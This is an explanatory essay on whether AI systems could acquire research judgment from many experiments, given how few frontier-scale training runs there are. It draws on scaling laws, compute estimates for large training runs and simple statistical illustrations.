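# Scarce Frontier-Scale Training Runs and the Learning of Research Judgment

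## The argument about learning from many experiments, and the objection from scale

Research judgment in the field of AI, which many writers call "research taste", is the ability to choose problems and experiments well and to draw the right conclusions from results. One argument that AI systems will acquire good research judgment is that they can learn from far more experiments than any human could in a career. The objection is that the most important decisions concern the largest training runs, which are rare, and small runs may not show what large ones will do.

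### Training runs and the order of work

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set during a training run. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures the model's prediction error on that text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gives it one quarter. An algorithm called the optimizer changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely.

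Before a run starts, researchers choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how big each change to the parameters is) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between changes). The outcome of the run is the final loss, the test scores and the way the model behaves.

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. They commonly approximate a run's total as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon and four universities, describes a small run that trains a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens. The run takes one Nvidia B200 chip about 45 hours and uses 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by this approximation. The largest runs use more than a million times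 as much. A frontier-scale run is one whose compute comes close to the largest anyone has used at the time, so the threshold rises each year.

Developers work their way up to such a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sketch a typical month at a leading company. Individual researchers do miniature runs to find bugs in their code, and each team does about one small run a week. The most promising ideas go on to larger tests, and those that pass go into the company's next big run. An "experiment" means much the same thing at every level. As Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes it, someone trains a new model from scratch and checks whether a change to the training process made it better. Each experiment takes engineering time as well as chips, so researchers are often limited in how many they can do.

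Because this ladder starts with small runs, a team drops any idea that would fail in a small run but succeed in a large one, and nobody learns that it would have worked. The record of large runs therefore consists mostly of ideas that did well in small ones.

### Research judgment and the decisions that need it

Eli Lifland, a co-author of that forecast, defined research taste broadly in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. He included anything that goes into choosing better experiments or interpreting them, up to setting the overall direction of research. *TastyBench*, a forum post about an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (which problem to work on, which anomaly to chase) and tactical taste (how to design the experiment and read an ambiguous result). Kokotajlo and Lifland also define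 it more briefly as "how fast you learn from experiments".

The skill matters because it helps researchers get more from limited compute. Lifland says a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked people they knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. These are only a few guesses, but they suggest that practitioners see large differences even among highly selected staff.

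Better judgment could also speed up its own improvement. In the AI Futures Project's current model, as Lifland explained it to AXRP, each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI systems better at choosing experiments, which raises research effort by *M* orders of magnitude. Another tenfold gain in efficiency then requires β orders of magnitude more accumulated research. If *M* is larger than β, progress speeds up faster than exponentially, even with no new chips. The pace of progress therefore depends heavily on what AI systems can learn to judge. A system that was excellent at choosing small experiments but poor at choosing large ones would have a lower *M* than one would estimate from its record on small experiments.

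Only a frontier-scale run can fully test several kinds of decision. The data mixture is the clearest example. Suppose a team wants 5% of its training text to come from a collection of excellent mathematics that holds 100 billion tokens. A small run on 8 billion tokens draws 0.4 billion from the collection without repeating any text. A large run on 15 trillion tokens needs 750 billion, so it goes through the whole collection seven and a half times. Only the large run tests the effect of repetition, even though both runs use the same percentage.

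Architecture, the layout of the network, raises a similar worry because a design may help only once the network is big enough to use it. The optimizer also has to stay stable throughout a run, and a large run has many more steps in which something can go wrong. Lin and colleagues treat such choices as dependent on the model and its training set-up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, and note that a new data mixture or learning-rate schedule may help one model at one budget and hurt another.

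The division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning is perhaps the hardest choice to test with small models. Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed at least some of the time, because when every attempt at a task gets the same score, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A small pretrained model may fail every attempt at a task that a large one solves one time in ten, and a team that tested only the small model would conclude that reinforcement learning on that task was a waste of money.

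### The data-volume argument

The case for expecting AI systems to develop good research judgment from sheer experience has three premises.

1. Research judgment is largely the prediction of outcomes. Someone who can foresee which changes will work, and by how much, will pick good experiments.
2. Prediction improves with feedback. A forecaster who commits to a guess, sees the result and corrects the error gets better at guessing.
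3. AI systems can see more outcomes than a person can.

If this is right, AI systems can develop better research judgment than people have. *You can't skip exploration* (2025), Oliver Sourbut's essay on the role of experiments in research, states the idea most fully. Sourbut lists the advantages AI systems would have in principle: copies of a system can share their experiences directly, there can be a great many copies, and together they would have a "total observation quantity far outstripping the longest-lived human experts". He does not claim to know how good their judgment could become.

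A researcher who completed one small run a week for forty years would see about 2,000 outcomes. Wang and colleagues assembled 2,653 experiment records for a single paper, and a language model can read records like these in far less time than it took to produce them. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since people also learn from their colleagues' results and from published papers. Sourbut himself suggests that a fairer comparison may be with a whole research organisation, which outlives its members, though they can pass on what they know only slowly and in part. Someone also has to pay for the experiments, whether people or AI systems learn from them, but AI systems have the advantage that every copy can learn from every result.

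Wang and colleagues have built a research programme on the link between judgment and prediction. They start from the fact that testing ideas takes far more resources than proposing them. They define a research world model as a model that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. It takes a description of the experimental set-up *E*, a proposed change *a* and a history *H* of earlier results, and outputs the expected gain, *ĝ* = *f*(*E*, *a*, *H*). Their long-term aim is to train such models on large and varied collections of research records, which would put the data-volume argument into practice.

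Researchers mean more by judgment than prediction. Somebody has to come up with the proposals, which is a different skill from recognising a good one. Some experiments are also worth running precisely because nobody can predict their results. Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, which is how much a decision improves, on average, if the person making it sees a result first. A run that is almost certain to succeed may have very little of this value. Even so, working out an experiment's value requires probabilities for its possible results, so the premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that good prediction is a large part of good judgment.

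Feedback is harder to get than the argument implies. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine training AI systems on tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs from the six months after the system's training data ends. They warn that the right answers to such tasks seem very hard to obtain. For a single small experiment, the difficulty is mostly expense, since running it gives the answer, but it may stay unclear for years whether a research direction was good.

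A system may also learn less from each result than a person does. Sourbut concedes that the standard training method for neural networks seems to need far more examples than people do, though he thinks larger models and newer techniques may be closing the gap. If a system needs a hundred results to learn what a person learns from one, it would learn from 2,000 records about what a person learns from 20. *TastyBench* lists the size of this gap among its open questions. Judgment also goes out of date. Sourbut compares it to capital that loses value as the research frontier moves, and he expects it to lose value quickly in a field that changes as fast as AI. An intuition about what works in this year's largest runs may be a poor guide to next year's.

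Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason to expect superhuman research judgment that doesn't depend on the volume of experiments. They argue that human researchers differ widely in judgment, with no sign of the differences levelling off at the top, so the best people alive are probably nowhere near the limit. This is a reason to think much better judgment is possible, but it doesn't explain how an AI system would acquire it. Learning from a great many experiments is the most obvious answer.

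### The objection from scale

The objection accepts that AI systems can see a huge number of outcomes, and points out that nearly all of them will come from small runs. Suppose a design change gives a gain *G* in a large run and *G* + *b* in a small one, and that chance variation between small runs has variance σ². A team that estimates *G* by averaging *n* small runs will have an expected squared error of

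*b*² + σ²/*n*.

More small runs can make the sampling error as small as anyone likes, but they don't reduce the difference between a change's effect at small scale and its effect at large scale. Suppose a change lowers the loss in small runs by 0.02 on average, give or take 0.01 per run. A hundred runs would measure that average to within about 0.001. If the change does 0.03 worse at large scale, it will still raise the loss there by 0.01, and the team won't discover this however many small runs it does.

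People who expect rapid progress from automated research accept part of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that some kinds of research "lose most of their value if you run the cheaper versions of experiments", although they think other kinds do not. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) discuss two related obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of systems could take months. They reply that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for experiments and training runs. That helps with runs of today's size, but if developers use the saved compute to train more capable models, as they often have, the largest runs at any given time stay as rare as before.

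For the objection to defeat the data-volume argument, three claims must all be true.

1. Large outcomes are few.
2. Small outcomes do not inform about large ones.
3. Nothing else can stand in for the missing large outcomes.

If there were plenty of large runs, AI systems could learn from those. If small runs are informative about large ones, the systems can learn from the thousands of small-run results. Even if neither is true, a system might make up for the missing data in another way, for instance with measurements taken partway through a large run, with what human experts already know, or by reasoning from theory. Sourbut points out that a good enough simulation would also work, since researchers could run their experiments inside it.

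The serious version of the claim that small outcomes "do not inform" large ones is that small runs are too weak or misleading a guide for the choices where most of the money is at stake. Hardly anyone believes the more extreme version, that small results have no bearing at all on large ones. A team choosing between two optimizers for its next big run should pay for a small run only if some possible result would change its choice. If the extreme version were true, no result should, and the small run would be useless for this purpose even if it were free. The serious version could well be true of some outcomes and false of others. For example, a team might forecast a large model's loss accurately and still have little idea how the model will behave.

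The strength of the objection depends on whether *b* in the formula is predictable. If the gap between small and large runs follows a pattern, a learner can infer it from runs of several sizes and correct for it without seeing many of the largest, but if the gap differs for every design change, each change needs its own large test. Human researchers face the same gap, so even if the objection is entirely correct, AI systems may be no worse off than the people they would replace. The evidence on the three claims follows in the order above, starting with the number of large runs.

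## How many frontier-scale runs there are, and what each one teaches

Companies rarely publish how much compute a training run used, so any count of large runs depends on outside estimates. The fullest come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models. When a developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch calculates the compute from those. Otherwise it uses the number of chips and the length of the run or, failing that, the model's test scores. When Epoch tested the last method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

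### Two ways of counting

The simpler way to count frontier-scale runs is to set a fixed compute threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly half its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It listed another 22 that probably fell below the threshold but may have reached it. A newer Epoch table, which runs to June 2026, includes at least three later models with estimates above the threshold (xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max), bringing the total to at least 36. The real number is almost certainly higher, because the table has no compute figure for many other recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast a total of between 103 and 306 by the end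 of 2028.

Runs above this fixed threshold will soon be plentiful, but passing it won't make a run frontier-scale, because the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a record-breaking run falls below a tenth of the new record after about 17 months. GPT-4 used only about 4% as much training compute as Grok 4, whose run is the largest known.

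A relative threshold is more useful to someone planning the next record run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run up to then. The median year since 2010 has had three. The count has risen by about 11% a year, which would take it to 11 in 2030, though Epoch calls this trend weak. Working back from 2030 at that rate gives six or seven for 2025.

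Epoch's estimates for individual models roughly agree. Five models released in 2025 have estimates above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
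| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is exactly at the threshold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was just above it, but Epoch listed it as still in training. A few others may belong in the table, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch thinks it passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but gives no figure. The industry therefore produced between five and perhaps ten frontier-scale outcomes in the year, and no company had inside knowledge of more than a few of them.

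The number of frontier-scale runs can't grow much. In Epoch's central projection, all notable models together use about five times the compute of the largest run. That leaves room for at most 40 other runs at a tenth of the largest size, and only if nobody trains anything smaller. Epoch also estimates that the largest runs last about 100 days, so a cluster just big enough for one could complete three or four a year if it did nothing else.

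### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI labels three of the five estimates in the table (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) as speculative, which means accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. That is a lot of uncertainty for judging whether one run was within a factor of ten of another.

The table's figure for GPT-4.5, for example, comes from the model's test scores. But when Epoch AI estimated what the run cost, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, with the chips at 40% of their peak speed, comes to about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, four times the figure in the table. Epoch has also argued that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the reverse of the order above.

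Even rough estimates are mostly missing for 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run. If the fivefold trend had continued, the record would have been above 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, or growth may have slowed, for which there is some evidence. Epoch wrote in an analysis of GPT-5 that growth in training compute had slowed while companies kept building data centres. Epoch analyst Josh You told the AI publication Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP until 2027.

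Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as a run. Epoch's projections count a model only if it involved a new training run, so they don't count DeepSeek-R1 separately, because DeepSeek made it by further training its existing model V3. Yet Epoch's mid-2025 list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch presumes that OpenAI made its early reasoning models by further training GPT-4o and its smaller version. Epoch guessed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the original model's training compute. It made sense to leave runs of that size out of the count, but by late 2025, Transformer reported, the cost of effective post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. Epoch says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

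Release dates suggest that companies no longer do a new pretraining run for each reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 twelve weeks later and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. Both gaps are shorter than the 100 days a record-size run takes, so some of these models probably share a pretrained base, although OpenAI could also have overlapped the runs. Counting releases therefore overstates the number of large pretraining runs, but a count of pretraining runs alone leaves out reinforcement-learning runs that may cost as much. A company may also learn more from each reinforcement-learning run. If it trains the same base model twice with different reinforcement-learning methods, it can compare two outcomes from the same starting point, which it almost never gets to do with pretraining.

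According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened safeguards. Two weeks is about a seventh of a 100-day run, so such a pause delays an outcome but hardly changes the number of runs in a year. Monitoring may matter more over time, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference (running a model to produce text). OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

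### Experiments and final runs

The run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of what a company spends on research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

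| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, the share is about 12%. The OpenAI figure also depends on a guess by Epoch, which assumed that $1 billion of research compute reported as spread over "multiple years" was spread over two. Even so, only a very large error would make final runs the larger part. Denain and Wu also warn that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

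A company spends this much on experiments because a mistake in the final run is expensive. At about $2 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 gives a cost of around $400 million. The small run that Lin and colleagues describe uses one chip for 45 hours. At $5 an hour, it costs $225, so the cost of GPT-4.5 would pay for almost two million such runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the aim as making sure the algorithms are right before betting the compute on a large run, according to Transformer.

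A frontier-scale run takes chips as well as money. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

These limits loosen quickly below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025, up from about 390,000 a year earlier. It says that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-sized runs. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development. A company with this much compute could repeat a GPT-4-sized run as an experiment using only a small share of its chips.

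### One result for many decisions

During a large run, the training software records the loss at every step, producing many thousands of readings, and researchers test partly trained versions of the model. These measurements show whether training is stable and, when something goes wrong, may show when the problem started.

A company can't tell from one frontier-scale run what would have happened with a different design, even though it collects thousands of readings. If the new model uses a new optimizer, a new data mixture and 28 other changes, every reading, including the final loss, reflects the combined effect of all 30. To measure the optimizer's effect, the company would have to train a second model that was the same in every other way, and it has little reason to do that when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

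One might hope that a series of large runs would eventually separate the changes, since different runs include different ones. Suppose first that the effects simply add up. The result of run *i* is then

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = μ + β<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>*i*1</sub> + … + β<sub>30</sub>*x*<sub>*i*30</sub> + ε<sub>*i*</sub>,

where μ is the result without any of the changes, *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if run *i* includes change *j* and 0 if it doesn't, β<sub>*j*</sub> is the effect of that change, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is chance variation. Twenty runs give 20 equations, but there are 31 unknowns even before the chance variation. If one set of effects fits the results, so do infinitely many others.

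For example, a team that knows its baseline loss might do two runs. The first includes changes A and B and lowers the loss by 0.05. The second includes B and C and lowers it by 0.03. Perhaps A lowers the loss by 0.05, B has no effect and C lowers it by 0.03. Perhaps A lowers it by 0.02, B lowers it by 0.03 and C has no effect. Or perhaps B raises it by 0.03, while A lowers it by 0.08 and C by 0.06. The team should keep B in the second case and drop it in the third, but both cases fit the results exactly, so the team can't tell from these runs which to do.

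If only two or three of the 30 changes have a real effect, and the team includes or leaves out each one independently of the others, 20 runs may be enough to find them. But companies don't choose changes independently. A team that believes in a new optimizer keeps using it in every later run, so the results can't separate its effect from that of anything else adopted at the same time. The changes may also affect one another, and 30 changes make 435 pairs.

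It is more realistic to assume that small runs have already given a fair idea of each effect. A large run then checks the total. If small runs predicted that the 30 changes would together lower the loss by 0.30, and the large run shows a drop of 0.20, the team knows that the prediction was too high. It doesn't know whether every change had a third less effect than predicted or one of them did much worse.

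GPT-4.5 shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4's, and Transformer describes the model as "widely seen as disappointing". You, an outsider, said he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was a disaster from the company's point of view. His impression is weak evidence of what OpenAI had expected.

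Even if he was right, it isn't clear what a researcher should have learned from the result. Extra pretraining may have stopped yielding worthwhile gains. The data may have had too little good code, or Anthropic may have had better methods, in which case a large model trained with those methods would have done well. OpenAI put less compute into pretraining GPT-5 and relied more on reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because reinforcement learning was the cheaper way to improve a model at the time, regardless of what had happened with GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would be worth scaling again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

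By Epoch's speculative estimates, Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while GPT-5 scored 150. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two may be equally capable, but the scores don't suggest that Grok 4 had an eightfold advantage in compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result instead of improving its algorithms. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their data, architecture and reinforcement learning, and comparing only two models isn't enough to tell which difference explains the result.

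### How many outcomes a fair test would need

The two invented cases below use standard statistical formulas to show roughly how far a handful of runs a year falls short.

*Illustration 1: comparing two optimizers.* A company wants to know whether a new optimizer improves a test score in frontier-scale runs. Chance makes the score vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, and the true improvement is σ/2. The company will train *n* models with each optimizer and compare the averages. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number it needs is

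*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A small correction, because the company has to estimate σ from the same runs, makes it 64. That is 128 runs in all. At GPT-4.5's price they would cost about $50 billion, and the whole industry, at six or seven frontier-scale runs a year, would take around 20 years to do them. An improvement as large as σ would still need about 17 runs with each optimizer.

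The problem is less severe for some measurements than this suggests. Two pretraining runs that differ only in their random starting point usually finish with very similar losses, so σ is small and many useful changes have effects much larger than it. A single pair of runs, with and without the change, might then be enough if anyone were willing to pay for both. A company that compares this year's model with last year's has no such pair, and every other difference between the two models adds to the variation.

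*Illustration 2: recognising a good judge.* Suppose someone, whether a person or an AI system, predicts before each large run whether a particular decision will pay off, and is right 70% of the time. How many predictions would it take to tell this judge from someone who tosses a coin? With an 80% chance of recognising the judge, and a 5% risk that a coin-tosser passes the same test, the formula is

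*n* ≈ [1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 37.

The judge passes by getting at least 24 of the 37 right. If four outcomes a year are available, the test takes a little over nine years. At the current rate of growth, the runs in the fifth year would use more than 600 times the compute of those in the first, so by the end of the test much of the judge's record would concern runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

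The number of outcomes needed depends strongly on how good the judge is. Someone who is right 90% of the time needs only eight outcomes, or two years, to pass a test of the same strictness. Someone who is right 60% of the time needs about 153, or 38 years, even though an edge of that size could be worth a lot of money when each decision affects a run costing hundreds of millions. A company with few large runs could therefore still notice an outstanding judge, but it would find it very hard to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. The scarcity also affects training, because a system that learns from the outcomes of its predictions has the same few results to learn from.

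Asking for more predictions about each run helps less than one might expect, because they tend to be right or wrong together. If a judge makes *m* predictions about the same run and their errors have correlation ρ, they are worth only about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two, and at that correlation no number of predictions about a single run is worth more than two. It helps more to ask for a number than for a yes or no. A judge who forecasts the final loss of a large run to within 0.01 has passed a much harder test than one who says only that it will improve, and one outcome is enough to show whether that forecast was close.

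## Forecasting a large run's loss from small runs

Developers already try to forecast a large run's final loss before they pay for it. They fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses of small runs and use it to calculate the loss of a much larger one. If these forecasts are accurate, the objection's second claim, that the outcomes of small runs provide no information about those of large ones, is false at least for loss.

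### The formula and the procedure

The most widely used scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, is

*L*(*p*, *d*) = ε + ζ/*p*<sup>ι</sup> + η/*d*<sup>κ</sup>.

*L* is the loss of a model with *p* parameters trained on *d* tokens. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because it couldn't know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The term ζ/*p*<sup>ι</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and η/*d*<sup>κ</sup> is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants ζ and η set how large these two terms are, while the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink as *p* and *d* grow. If ι is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters reduces ζ/*p*<sup>ι</sup> by 19%.

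Researchers estimate the five constants in four steps.

1. They train a ladder of models, each perhaps twice the size of the one before, on several amounts of text.
2. At each size they try many combinations of hyperparameters and keep the lowest loss.
3. They find the constants that bring the formula closest to those losses.
4. They put the *p* and *d* of the planned run into the formula and calculate its loss.

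A single run can supply several of the data points. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, a study from Meta and New York University, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saved each model at eight points during training. They then trained each saved copy a little longer while lowering the learning rate to almost zero, as at the end of a complete run. This gave them results for eight amounts of training text with a fraction of the compute needed for eight separate runs.

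The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget. Training takes about 6*pd* FLOP, so a team with a fixed budget *C* can have more parameters only if it uses fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when ιζ/*p*<sup>ι</sup> = κη/*d*<sup>κ</sup>, and it follows that

*p* ∝ *C*<sup>κ/(ι+κ)</sup>, *d* ∝ *C*<sup>ι/(ι+κ)</sup> and *L* − ε ∝ *C*<sup>−ικ/(ι+κ)</sup>.

If both exponents are 0.3, a team with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The reducible loss, the part above ε, then falls by half.

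OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the best-known success. According to the GPT-4 technical report (2023), the company fitted a law of this last kind to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from the run, and came very close to the final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. This shows that a forecast across four orders of magnitude of compute can succeed, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which forecast to publish and companies rarely publicize failures. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of the small models used at most about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is perhaps a hundred times more than the runs in most of the studies below.

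Researchers still disagree about the best formula. Hoffmann's law adds the effects of model size and data, as if neither influenced the other. According to *Skaling* (2026), this makes its estimates too high or too low at the edges of the range of models used for the fit. The paper proposes a law in which size and data interact, and fits it only to runs with a small model or a small amount of text. This law matched the accuracy of Hoffmann's law fitted to the full grid of model sizes and text amounts, while needing up to ten times less compute.

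### Why two famous scaling laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had already published an influential set of scaling laws in 2020, but their advice on how to use more compute was different from that of Hoffmann's team. Kaplan's group found that the best number of parameters grows with compute *C* as *C*<sup>0.88</sup>, or as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> after a correction for batch size, while Hoffmann's group found *C*<sup>0.5</sup>. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means using 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, while an exponent of 0.5 means using 3.2 times as many of each.

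Developers used Kaplan's rule to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's group then trained a model called Chinchilla by its own rule, and it outperformed larger models that had used about the same compute. Developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for the compute that the new rule saves, which depends on the size of the run.)

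Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out what had gone wrong. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs, on two collections of web text. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one aspect of the method at a time.

| Change to the method | Exponent (RefinedWeb) | Exponent (OpenWebText2) |
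|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also fit the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out when counting compute. The omission understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and 90% for the smallest.

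The warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's group made it equally long for every model, at about 1.6 billion tokens. That was more text than the smallest models should have seen in their entire runs, so these models seemed to need more data than they did. The group also used the same batch size for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred updates.

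Hoffmann's group had suggested that Kaplan's learning-rate decay caused the discrepancy, but Porian and colleagues found that correcting it hardly changed the exponent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines a related discrepancy in how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's group reported an exponent of 0.057, while Hoffmann's figures imply 0.155 to 0.178. They differ partly because Kaplan's group left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, when it counted compute. Kaplan's form of the law fits better when compute is counted that way, and Hoffmann's fits better with total compute.

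All three of the mistakes that mattered affected the smallest models most. Errors at the small end tilt the fitted line, so its predictions get worse the further a team extrapolates. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, Kaplan's uncorrected fit puts the best model size at about 3.8 trillion parameters, while Chinchilla had 67 billion by Porian's count.

For two years the field drew the wrong conclusion from small runs, which seems to support the objection. But the runs in the Porian study gave the right exponent once the team had fixed the method, and none used more than about 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Porian's team already knew which answer to expect, though. A researcher in 2020 who had corrected the last layer and the warmup would have seen the exponent fall to 0.60 and might well have stopped there.

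### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning explains such experiences, which led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to models of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 million and 134 million to check their methods, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, batch size and warmup length, and they trained almost 3,500 configurations across the four sizes used for fitting.

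The scaling law was accurate only with 256 configurations at each size. With four, no law was visible, and with 16, the losses were too erratic for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly. In the team's most thorough version, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character (a measure of loss that can be compared across models that split text into tokens differently).

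Other details had less effect on whether a law appeared at all. Counting the embedding layer or the last layer as parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, although Porian's team had found that it barely affected the best division of compute. A shortcut that does little harm to one forecast may therefore make another much less accurate.

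Small models need so much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of at least one such result with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger. If only the small models are poorly tuned, the loss appears to fall faster with size than it really does, and the forecast for a frontier-scale run is too optimistic.

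The accurate forecasts apply only to the best configuration at each size. Lourie's team also tried to predict the loss of individual configurations that were reasonably good but not the best. Its most accurate model, which let the best settings shift with scale, had a typical error of 0.08 bits per character at 268 million parameters, about 18 times the error for the best configuration. A neural network trained for the same task did worse. Researchers who want to predict the result of a particular experiment face this harder problem, because they rarely know whether their settings are the best.

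Models of these sizes can be tuned thoroughly because each run uses little compute. If a team increases parameters and tokens in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. AI systems could do much of this tuning, since it consists mainly of launching runs and recording results.

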